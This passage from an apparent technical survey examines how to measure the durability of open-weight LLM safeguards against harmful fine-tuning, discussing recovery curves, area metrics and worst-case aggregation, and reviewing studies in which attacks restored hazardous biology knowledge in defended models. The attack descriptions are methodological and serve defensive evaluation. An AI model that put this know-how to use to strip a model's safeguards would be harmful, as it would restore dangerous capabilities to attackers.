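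Adding more questions can't reduce the variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack three times, and only one run ended with more than 40% of answers flagged as harmful. With τ at 40%, the capability would count as recovered only in that run, even if the scoring were perfect. An evaluator with limited computing time may learn more from a second or third run than from thousands of extra questions.

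### Curves that rise and fall

Harmful capability can rise and then fall, perhaps because continued training damages the model. Suppose an attack produces these scores and τ is 0.60.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (invented) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The score h first rises above τ between steps 100 and 200. Lasting recovery, after which h stays above τ for the rest of the test, comes between steps 300 and 400. The score peaks at 0.64 at step 500. If the test had stopped at step 300, the final score would have been 0.48 and the safeguard would have appeared to hold.

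The first crossing is the relevant result for an attacker who can test each checkpoint, and the recovery cost defined above uses it. An attacker who can't tell a good answer from a confident wrong one may not know when to stop, so lasting recovery better describes what they need. The first crossing is the safer headline figure because it is never higher than the figure for lasting recovery, but it is more sensitive to noise.

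An attacker with a larger budget can stop early, so the capability available within a budget is the highest h among the checkpoints reached within it that meet the floor. This value never falls as the budget grows. Evaluators should still publish the original curve, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

The table gives wording for each kind of result.

| Result | What to report |
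|---|---|
| h is already at τ at the first checkpoint of the attack | "At most" that checkpoint |
| h crosses τ between two checkpoints | Both checkpoints |
| h never reaches τ | "More than" the longest attack, with the highest h |
| h reaches τ only when g is below the floor | "No usable recovery" within the longest attack, with both scores |
| h reaches τ and falls back | The interval of the first crossing, the maximum and the final score |

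Each entry also needs the values of τ and γ, the number of questions and the number of repeats. For B at τ = 0.60, a fair report would be "not recovered within 500 steps; highest score 0.45; one run".

### Six safeguards under a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker simply keeps training. They applied six safeguards to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Four of the safeguards are meant to stop harmful training from working:

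- Vaccine teaches the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations.
- VAA disturbs the weights instead and concentrates on the training examples that the model handles worst.
- SAM-unlearning suppresses harmful answers in a way meant to survive small changes to the weights.
- Booster simulates one step of an attack and penalises the progress that step makes.

The other two, CTRAP and SDD, are meant to make a model useless if it becomes harmful. CTRAP simulates a harmful step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this behavior should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

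The attack used low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful prompts, each paired with an answer that complies. Training made three passes through the data at eight pairs per step, for a total of 3,375 steps. The team attacked each of four models under each of six safeguards at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, for 72 defended runs. They also ran the same attacks on the four models without safeguards.

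At each of 21 checkpoints, the StrongREJECT judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the attack data. General capability was the average score on four tests with 600 questions in total.

Harmfulness ended above its level at release in all 72 defended runs. It rose by an average of 0.372 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

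A rise in every run is strong evidence that the safeguards erode, but "higher than at release" is a very low threshold for recovery. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each average score is at most 0.016, so the smallest rise, 0.022, could be mostly noise. On Llama-3.1, requiring defended models to fully match the undefended model's score would be too strict. None of the six had done so by the last checkpoint, though the largest gap was only 0.013. If the threshold allows scores up to 0.02 below the undefended model's, all six had recovered.

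The general capability scores change how some of the other runs look. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Run | Harmfulness | General capability, release to end | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 | +19% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 | −13% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 | −44% |
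| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 | −11% |

The attack on Vaccine clearly worked, because it left the model more harmful and better at the general tests. The final CTRAP model passes a 20% floor but fails a 10% one. That failure is uncertain, because the model's score of 0.501 is 0.016 below the 10% floor and the standard error of the four-test average is about 0.02.

VAA's recovery curve on Qwen3 rose and then fell, so with τ at 0.30, testing only the last checkpoint would miss that the curve had crossed the threshold. By the end, the model's general score was close to chance on four-choice questions, so the final model would be of little use. Whether the attacker could have used the model at the curve's peak depends on the general score at that checkpoint.

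VAA on Zephyr is the exception among the 24 combinations of model and safeguard. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, so for any threshold above that, recovery under these attacks would take more than 3,375 steps. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only 0.425 on the general tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the safeguard would hold under a longer attack.

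The team attributes the erosion to the fact that each safeguard was trained against a limited attack, such as a small disturbance or a single simulated step, so continued training eventually moves the weights beyond the region that the safeguard protects. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, since the team did not vary the size of the disturbance or the length of the simulated attack.

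Each run used one random se, and all runs used the same data and objective. After the first pass, the attacker was repeating the same examples, so the curves don't measure the effect of 20,000 different pairs. The team also adapted SAM-unlearning from a method for removing biological knowledge, so its result here is weak evidence about the original method.

### Why an early checkpoint is not a short attack

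The score at step 33 of a long run can differ from the result of a 33-step attack, because training runs usually change their learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the learning rate started at zero, climbed to its peak over 337 steps and then declined until step 3,375.

If the learning rate rose linearly, it was still below 10% of its peak at step 33. The learning rates of the first 33 steps would then add up to the equivalent of about 1.6 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who planned for 33 steps, and spent the same proportion of them on warmup, would reach the peak after three steps and total about 16 peak-rate steps. By this rough measure, that is ten times as much training. The long run doesn't reach the same total until about step 104.

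A count of the steps to recovery taken from the early part of a long run may therefore be several times higher than what an attacker needs. The comparison with the undefended model is still fair, because both models follow the same schedule.

The direct solution is to run a separate attack for each length, with its own learning-rate schedule. Attacks ending at each of the study's 21 checkpoints would take 10,516 steps in total, about three times as many as one long run. An option that takes fewer steps is a single run with a brief warm-up followed by a constant learning rate, which makes every checkpoint resemble the end of a shorter attack. The evaluator can then check a few lengths around the crossing with separate runs.

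### Checking that the attack was long enough

Researchers studying image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier. An attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it, usually refining the changes over many iterations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised evaluators to plot success against iterations until the curve levels off, and to check that doubling the iterations doesn't increase success. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used curves to evaluate 15 attacks and 16 defended models, because scores at a few chosen settings may not fully describe a defence.

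The doubling test can mislead in fine-tuning, where training steps replace iterations. Safeguard A has the same score at steps 150 and 300, so it would pass the test and then fail by step 400. h must rise before a flat curve is convincing evidence that more steps won't help the attacker. If h is still near its starting level, the curve may be flat because the attack hasn't taken effect yet.

The learning-rate schedule can also flatten the end of a curve. Under the schedule described above, the rate had fallen to about 28% of its peak by step 2,292 and continued towards zero. A curve may level off over the last thousand steps because the weights have almost stopped changing. To double the length of the attack properly, the evaluator has to restart it with a schedule planned for 6,750 steps.

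Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. They also recommend reporting the size of the change an attack needs instead of its success rate, because every attack should eventually succeed if the attacker may change a picture without limit. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. An attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch, which is a good reason to report how much effort recovery takes.

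*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an unlearning metric based on how quickly a model relearns what it had lost. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines both how much knowledge returns and how many steps that takes. It scores how accessible the removed knowledge still is inside each model before any attack, then compares that score with the results of relearning. The score's rank correlation was 0.35 with the amount regained and −0.70 with the number of steps, so it predicted the speed of relearning much better than the amount. This may be because most of the models regained a lot by the end of the attack, which would leave few differences in the amount to predict.

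## Area under the curve as a summary

A recovery cost depends only on where the curve crosses a threshold. The area under the curve needs no threshold and uses every checkpoint. Dividing the area by the length of the attack gives the curve's average height, which is easier to read because it is on the same scale as h.

### The average height of two curves

Evaluators usually estimate the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines. The average height over each interval is then the mean of the scores at its two ends. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the average height of the whole curve is the mean of these interval averages.

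Safeguard A from the opening section holds at 0.25 until step 300 and jumps to 0.65 by step 400, so its interval values are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.37. Safeguard B rises to 0.45 by step 100 and stays there, so its values are 0.35 and then 0.45 four times, with a mean of 0.43. Lower is better for the developer, so A does better by area, although B does better by final score (0.45 against 0.65).

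The straight lines only guess at the values of h between checkpoints. If h never fell between checkpoints, using the lower score in each interval gives the smallest possible average, and using the higher score gives the largest. A's average then lies between 0.33 and 0.41, and B's between 0.41 and 0.45. A therefore does at least as well as B on this measure, wherever in their intervals the two jumps happened.

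### The attacker budgets behind an average

Suppose that attackers differ in how many steps they can afford, and that each one spends the whole budget. The average capability they end up with is

expected capability = sum over budgets x of (share of attackers with budget x) × h(x).

A plain area from 0 to T gives the same result as this formula when attackers' budgets are spread evenly between 0 and T. An evaluator who reports a plain area therefore assumes that an attacker is as likely to stop between steps 0 and 100 as between steps 400 and 500, and that nobody continues past T.

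Other assumptions can reverse the ranking. The table compares A and B under four of them. The last row shows the comparison if the test had continued to step 1,000 and both models had kept their final scores.

| Assumed attacker budgets | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 500 steps | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 80% at 100 steps, 20% at 500 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 20% at 100 steps, 80% at 500 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
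| Spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 steps | 0.51 | 0.44 |

If attackers have budgets of either 100 or 500 steps, A is better as long as fewer than half of them have the larger budget. Further testing of the models can't determine that share. An evaluator with a defensible estimate of how attackers' budgets are distributed should use it as the weights. An evaluator without one can publish the break-even point, here 50%, and let readers judge whether the actual share is above or below it.

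The weights don't matter if one curve is at or below the other at every level of effort, because its average is then never higher, whatever the weights. Researchers who evaluate classifiers rely on the same property. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes one cost curve as dominating another if it is nowhere above it. ROC curves plot a classifier's correct detections against its false alarms, and *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) points out that when two of them cross, the areas beneath them can't show which classifier is better. A and B cross between steps 300 and 400, so ranking them by a single number depends on the choice of weights.

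An average also treats harm as proportional to h. If a model that scores 0.45 gives an attacker no real help, B does no harm at any of these budgets and its average of 0.43 is misleading. The evaluator can instead average success, counting 1 where h has reached the threshold τ and 0 where it hasn't. If attackers' budgets are spread evenly up to 500 steps and τ is 0.60, between 20% and 40% of attackers succeed against A and none succeed against B. With τ at 0.40, the share for A is the same, but between 80% and 100% succeed against B. This brings back the threshold that the area was meant to avoid, but it may be the better choice when a capability is useful only above some level.

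### The end of the test and the scale of the axis

The choice of T matters most when a safeguard fails late. If A and B kept their final scores after step 500, their average heights would be equal at T = 650, and every longer test would favour B. A developer who preferred A could stop at step 500 without breaking any rule. As T grows, the average approaches the level where the curve settles, so for a very long attack the area adds little information beyond the final score.

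One way to defend a choice of T is to show that the curves have levelled off by then. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which programs had 20 minutes to learn an unfamiliar task and were ranked by the area under their learning curves. The organisers later gave a set of methods two hours. The final score changed by more than 0.05 in only 13 of 72 pairs of method and task, which supports the 20-minute limit.

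The competition also used a logarithmic time axis, to reward programs that learned quickly. On that axis, the score at time t has a weight proportional to

1 ÷ (t + t₀),

where t₀ is a constant that the organisers set at 60 seconds. The first moment of a 20-minute run then counts 21 times as much as the last. As t₀ shrinks towards zero, the area approaches the starting score alone, and as t₀ grows, it approaches the plain average. Liu and colleagues checked how much this mattered. On one dataset, two teams changed places as t₀ varied, which can happen only if their curves cross. The overall ranking, which averaged each team's rank over ten datasets, barely moved.

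A logarithmic axis is useful when attackers' budgets are uncertain by orders of magnitude, because it gives each doubling of effort roughly equal weight once x is well above t₀. With t₀ at 100 steps, the averages for A and B become 0.32 and 0.41, and A's lead grows from 0.06 to about 0.10. But this axis also puts more weight on the early part of the curve, where an evaluator often knows least. With t₀ at 10 steps, the first hundred steps get 61% of the weight, and the invented table has no scores between steps 0 and 100. B's average could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.45, depending on when its jump came.

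Real attacks also tend to begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate is still climbing. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the warm-up takes up about 72% of a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 3,375, compared with 10% of a linear one. An average on the logarithmic scale would mostly reflect a period when the attack had hardly begun, so every safeguard would look good. A simple mean of the 21 published checkpoints would have the same problem, because 15 of them fall in the warm-up.

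### TamperTest

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes the area under the curve as the main measure for comparing safeguards. Unlike a final score, the area distinguishes a model that stays safe for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50.

Their measure combines harmful and general capability. At each checkpoint they compute

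- Safety = 1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio.
- Capability = mean accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions).
- Tamper resistance score = safety × capability.

The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under the tamper resistance score from the first step of the attack to the last. The published formula does not divide by T, but all the reported values are below 1, so they must be averages over the attack. In the notation used so far, the TRI is the average of (1 − h) × g, and higher is better.

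Dahlgren and Muhamed integrate the product of safety and capability over the attack, rather than multiplying their averages, because multiplying averages can give a positive score to a model that is never safe and capable at the same time. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, and fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Safety and capability each average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the model's TRI is 0. They prefer a product to a mean of the two because a product falls sharply when either one collapses, and they allow evaluators who care more about one to raise safety and capability to different powers.

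They tested eleven models, three of which had a safeguard against tampering. All three were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Besides TAR, the safeguards were latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, and representation rerouting (RR), which disrupts its internal representations of hazardous material. Each model faced four attacks, which differed in their data:

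- scientific documents on biology from a large public text collection;
- synthetic conversations about biology;
- the biology texts that accompany WMDP for use in unlearning;
- harmless text at first, followed by a switch to text on the hazardous topic.

Every attack updated all the weights for 500 steps, with eight examples per step. Checks every 100 steps used the same 100 questions per benchmark. The table gives the TRI averaged over the attacks.

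| Model | Safeguard against tampering | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | none | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | none | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | none | 0.194 |
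| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

The paper's text gives the TAR model 0.161 instead of 0.145 and doesn't explain the difference, though the model comes last with either figure. Its capability averaged 0.144 and its safety 0.917, which means it got about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the result. Most likely, the model often failed to give a valid answer, which the scoring would count as safe. Dahlgren and Muhamed similarly conclude that TAR achieves safety by damaging the model. Multiplying safety by capability gives such a model a low score, whereas an area based on safety alone would have given it a high one.

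### An undefended model in first place

Phi-3-Mini's place at the top of the table is harder to accept. The paper defines tamper resistance partly by how much fine-tuning it takes to recover removed knowledge, and nobody had removed any from Phi-3-Mini. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its high-quality synthetic training data may have made it robust, much as filtering did for the models of O'Brien and colleagues. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the TRI makes no adjustment for what a model could do at release. A model that scored 45% on WMDP-Bio and 65% on the general tests throughout the attack would have a TRI of about 0.358 without resisting anything.

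This also makes the comparison of model sizes hard to interpret. Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than both the 0.6B and 4B versions, and the paper concludes that tamper resistance appears unrelated to the number of parameters. But a larger undefended model usually knows more biology, which lowers its safety, and more of everything else, which raises its capability. The product of safety and capability is 0.25 if both accuracies are 50%, but only 0.16 if both are 80%. A middle-sized model could therefore score highest just because its accuracies are closer to 50%.

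The evidence that any safeguard helped the Llama models is very weak. LAT scored 0.321, and the paper's undefended baseline scored 0.316. That baseline is Llama 3.1, but the safeguards were applied to Llama 3, so even the 0.005 gap mixes the effect of LAT with the difference between the two releases. The table doesn't include the comparison needed to separate them, an undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct put through the same attacks.

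A gap of 0.005 is also smaller than the effect of an incidental setting. When Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the attacks on Llama 3.1 with four examples per step instead of eight, its TRI fell by 0.022, from 0.314 (0.316 in the main table) to 0.292, which would put it below the RR model. Using only 100 questions per benchmark adds more uncertainty, with a standard error in the TRI of up to about 0.03 for a model with safety near 0.5 and capability near 0.6. Part of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but these results are still too imprecise to rank the third, fourth and fifth places reliably.

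Dahlgren and Muhamed defend the metric by arguing that its rankings are stable. Phi-3-Mini, Qwen3 1.7B and the LAT model did well under all four attacks, and using a smaller batch changed the TRI by 0.022, about a tenth of the range across models (0.145 to 0.358). This is fair evidence that the TRI can distinguish the highest-scoring models from the lowest, but weaker evidence that it measures resistance. A model's accuracy at release is the same whatever attack follows, so a score that mostly reflected the released model would also give stable rankings. The batch-size test covered one undefended model, so it can't show whether a smaller batch would change the order of the safeguards.

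Averaging over attacks is a separate weakness, because a real attacker can choose the most effective one. A safeguard that scored 0.40 under three attacks and 0.10 under the fourth would average 0.325 and rank third.

The TRI also counts any loss of general capability during the attack against the safeguard. That makes sense at release, when ordinary users need a working model, but the developer has no reason to want a private copy to stay capable while an attacker retrains it. Suppose an attack leaves one model with h at 0.25 and g at 0.25, and another with h at 0.65 and g at 0.60. The first model is useless to the attacker and has a tamper resistance score of 0.19, while the second has regained all its hazardous knowledge and scores 0.21. The TRI would therefore penalize safeguards such as CTRAP and SDD, which try to make a model collapse under harmful training, when they work as intended.

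Temporary dips in the curve cause a smaller distortion. *TamperTest* reports that safety sometimes recovered partway through an attack, and gives this as a reason to measure the whole trajectory. But an attacker can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so the evaluator should take the area under the highest usable h reached so far. The invented curve in the previous section rose to 0.62, fell to 0.48 and rose again. Using the highest h so far raises its average from 0.535 to 0.563 if every checkpoint meets the floor.

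All these averages also stop at a small budget. Five hundred steps of eight examples, each at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, come to 8.2 million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens would cost about $1.30 in compute, at the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The TRI therefore averages over attackers who spend at most about $1.30 on the final training run.

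### Measuring against the undefended model

Dividing by the starting score looks like an easy way to adjust for what a model could do at release. Tang and Bharati (2026) do this in *PREEMPT* for a different kind of safeguard, the hidden signals that people add to images before publishing them. For a watermark, they measure how much of its hidden message is readable after each edit in a series, divide by the amount readable before any edits, and calculate the area under the resulting curve with the trapezoid rule. A watermark that survived every edit intact would score 1.

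The same division would be a mistake for the TRI. If a safeguard ruined a model so that it started an attack with a tamper resistance score of 0.15, the model would get a perfect 1 as long as its score was still 0.15 at the end.

Tang and Bharati have a better remedy for their other type of protection, which makes small changes to an image that are meant to spoil later AI editing. They measure how little the edited image resembles the original. Because any edit reduces the resemblance, they also make the same edits to unprotected images and subtract one similarity score from the other. After one edit to the content, style or layout, average similarity to the original was 0.729 for unprotected images and 0.469 for images protected by a method called MIST. The protection therefore accounts for only 0.26 of the drop from a perfect score of 1, and the rest would have happened without it.

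For recovery curves, this means taking the area between the undefended and defended models' curves under the same attack. If the undefended model in the running example stays at 0.65 throughout, A lowers the attacker's accuracy by an average of 0.28 and B by 0.22. An undefended model would score zero, so it could never come first. The subtraction doesn't change the order of A and B, because both protect the same model, but it makes comparisons between different models much fairer. The evaluator still has to report general capability at release separately, or a safeguard that destroys the model would again score very well.

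### When an area is worth reporting

The area under the curve is most useful for comparing several safeguards on one base model under one attack, particularly when none of them reaches the threshold. If τ is 0.60 and one model stays at 0.30 for the whole test while another stays at 0.55, both take "more than 500 steps" to recover, but the average heights of their curves show that the second is much closer to failing. One odd checkpoint also affects an average less than it affects a threshold crossing.

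The area under the curve is most misleading when a safeguard fails late. If a safeguard holds h at 0.25 until step 490 and then lets it jump to 0.65, its average height over 500 steps is about 0.26, almost as good as that of a safeguard that never fails. Yet an attacker who can run 490 steps can nearly always run ten more. The failure is clear from the final score, so an evaluator who publishes an area should report that score beside it, along with T, the scale of the axis and any weights, and should say whether the curves cross.

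## Taking the worst case across attacks

An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can choose it after studying the released model. An evaluator who has run several attacks on a safeguard therefore has to combine the attacks' recovery curves in a way that reflects this choice.

### One curve from several attacks

Let h_a(x) be the harmful capability that attack a restores with effort x. The worst-case curve is

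H(x) = the highest h_a that any tested attack reaches with effort x or less, counting only checkpoints where g ≥ γ.

The worst-case recovery cost at threshold τ is the lowest recovery cost among the tested attacks. It is also the effort at which H first reaches τ.

Suppose the evaluator tries a second attack on the invented safeguards A and B. With this attack, A's curve reaches 0.65 by step 100, while B's curve is the same as before.

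| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first attack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A, second attack | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A, average of the two | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A, worst case | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B, either attack | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

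Under the first attack alone, A took 300 to 400 steps to reach a threshold of 0.60. In the worst case across both attacks, it takes at most 100 steps, and the average height of its curve rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Averaging the two attacks gives a height of 0.49, which reflects only about half of that increase. The averaged curve also reaches 0.60 between steps 300 and 400, the same range as under the first attack alone. At step 200 the averaged curve is at 0.45, a score no attacker would get from A, because one attack gives 0.25 there and the other gives 0.65.

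With the new attack included, B's curve is at or below A's worst-case curve at every checkpoint, so B is at least as good as A for any distribution of attackers' budgets.

The evaluator should take the highest score across attacks at each level of effort, then calculate the area under the resulting curve. One attack may work quickly but level off at a low score, while another starts slowly and ends higher. An attacker would use whichever scores higher within their budget, so the area under the worst-case curve can be larger than the area for either attack.

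Intervals combine similarly. If one attack recovers the capability between steps 100 and 300 and another between steps 200 and 400, the faster recovery took between 100 and 300 steps. But if one attack fails over 5,000 steps and another fails over 500, the combined result is only that recovery takes more than 500 steps, since the shorter attack might have succeeded at step 501.

### Why testing gives only an upper limit

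The true recovery effort is the least effort that any possible attack would need, but an evaluator tries only a few attacks. Adding an attack to the test can lower the measured minimum but never raise it. One success at 100 steps therefore proves that 100 steps are enough, but if ten attacks fail over 500 steps, an untested attack might still succeed within that limit. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) makes the equivalent point about searching for harmful prompts, which is that a model's worst possible behaviour is at least as bad as the worst that testers find.

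A test can include many attacks and still cover little, because ten versions of low-rank fine-tuning with slightly different settings may all fail for the same reason. Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 65 models and found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success. Attacks with similar methods tended to succeed on the same models, while fine-tuning on biology texts had a pattern of success unlike that of any other attack. Testing a few attacks from each family is therefore likely to be more informative than testing many from one, though it still provides little evidence about how a safeguard would withstand a kind of attack nobody has tried.

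A developer can still make a precise claim by naming the attacks it covers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings on household safes as an example. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent for a model might be "no recovery at τ = 0.60 within 500 steps of full or low-rank fine-tuning on biology papers, at five learning rates".

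Qi and colleagues also distinguish between removing a safeguard by accident and removing it on purpose. An average over typical fine-tuning runs is a reasonable way to judge whether an ordinary user will remove it by accident, but a developer who wants to know whether any attacker can remove it on purpose has to look at the worst case.

### TAR, from thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) shows how much the choice between an average and a maximum can matter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced it (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, preprint 2024, final version 2025).

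The developer begins with an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. TAR then simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model still does badly on the hazardous topic. The objective also preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The main experiments used 750 of these weight adjustments.

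The result depended on how the team defined "badly". When they rewarded a high training loss for the attacker, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the model learned to raise the loss sharply for the first few steps and then let the attack proceed. When they rewarded uncertainty in the model's predictions instead, the model eventually resisted for all 64 steps. A test that lasted only a few steps could have missed this difference.

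For the final version, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity models, using 500 steps by default. The attacks varied in their data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and in whether they updated all the weights. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method from Li and colleagues. For each topic, it gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, both averaged over the attacks and under the most successful attack.

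| Topic | No safeguard | RMU, mean | RMU, highest | TAR, mean | TAR, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 71% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 51% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 46% | 28.6% | 36% |

On biology, TAR beats RMU by about 30 points on the mean across attacks but by only 3 on the maximum. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the TAR model's score at 30% or below, close to guessing, but six raised it above 50%, and the best of them almost reached the undefended model's score. TAR holds up better on the other two topics, where its worst-case lead over RMU is 13 and 10 points, though the best attack still recovered about half of the gap between guessing and the undefended score.

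Each of these scores is an average over three random seeds, so the best single run may have scored higher. The mean also depends on which attacks are included in the test. Adding ten more versions of an attack that TAR resists would improve its mean without making the model safer, while the maximum would stay the same. The team added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR, which is good practice, and the paper acknowledges that TAR was less robust to unfamiliar learning rates and to methods that train only a few weights.

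The claims became more modest between versions. The abstract of the 2024 preprint described safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". That claim was based on 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, after which the biology model averaged 31.3%. The final abstract replaces "thousands" with "hundreds". The preprint also defined a reasonable attacker as one using 1,000–5,000 steps, while the final version gives 500 steps as an example.

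Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues used TAR's published model and code to repeat three of its original attacks, five times each with different random seeds. They did the same for RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers towards noise. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the attacker's training data. At two of the learning rates tested in the original paper, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the one without the safeguard.

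The originally reported RepNoise scores fell within the range of the reruns, and turning off shuffling reproduced them. The original measurement was therefore accurate for one ordering of the data, but an attacker can try others. Changing the seed was also enough to make TAR fail. Qi and colleagues found further failures after switching to another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changing the attack's settings, or reformatting the test prompts.

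These reruns are strong evidence against both safeguards because they stay close to the attacks that the developers said the safeguards could withstand. They probably also influenced the final wording of the TAR paper, since it cites them and thanks five members of the team for discussions. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards may still increase the effort an attacker needs in some cases.

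### Luck and failed attempts

The maximum over many runs depends on two kinds of luck, which need different treatment. The first is that the order of the training data makes some attacked models more harmful than others. An attacker can keep the most harmful of five such models, so the evaluator should count this variation.

The highest score across attacks can be partly luck, and that luck is no use to an attacker. Suppose 40 attacks all fail and leave the model guessing independently on a four-choice test. The best of the 40 scores would average about 0.35 instead of 0.25 with 100 questions, and about 0.28 with 868. As with false crossings, the remedy is to retest the highest-scoring attack on held-back questions.

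The floor on general capability can create the same problem. Hossain and colleagues checked it with 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 0.45, the standard error is about 0.02, and their 10% limit allows a drop of 0.045. The most harmful of 40 trials that pass the floor will sometimes come from a damaged model that passed by chance. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces this risk, and retesting the selected model would reduce it further.

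A separate choice is whether to charge the attacker for runs that fail. The worst-case cost defined above includes only the successful run. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier runs, then

expected cost with retries = c ÷ p.

Suppose one attack needs 100 steps but works in only one run out of five, while another always works in 300. The worst case is 100 steps, but the first attack takes an average of 500 steps to succeed, compared with 300 for the second. An attacker with exactly 300 steps should choose the second attack, because three tries at the first succeed only 49% of the time.

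As with the search for good settings, later attackers can skip the failed attempts if the first attacker publishes a working recipe, so the effort spent on the successful run is the safer headline figure. The evaluator should also publish the number of attempts and how many succeeded. Comparisons between safeguards need a similar number of attempts on each, since a longer search tends to find an attack that takes less effort.

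### The best of eleven attacks and the best of nine

Che and colleagues report the most successful attack of each broad type. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints of each, and added TAR's published model. Five of their attacks searched for prompts that draw out the unlearned knowledge, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best checkpoint of four of the methods.

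| Method | At release | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Someone who tested RR only with prompts would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly. It also had the highest "unlearning score", 0.96 out of 1, which rewards a model for losing hazardous knowledge and keeping everything else. Yet tampering restored most of the knowledge it had removed. According to the paper's abstract, 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

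The TAR model, which appears to be the exception, was barely usable. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open questions, while the undefended model scored 0.78. Its MMLU score fell only from 0.64 to 0.54, so it could have passed a floor based on multiple-choice questions alone.

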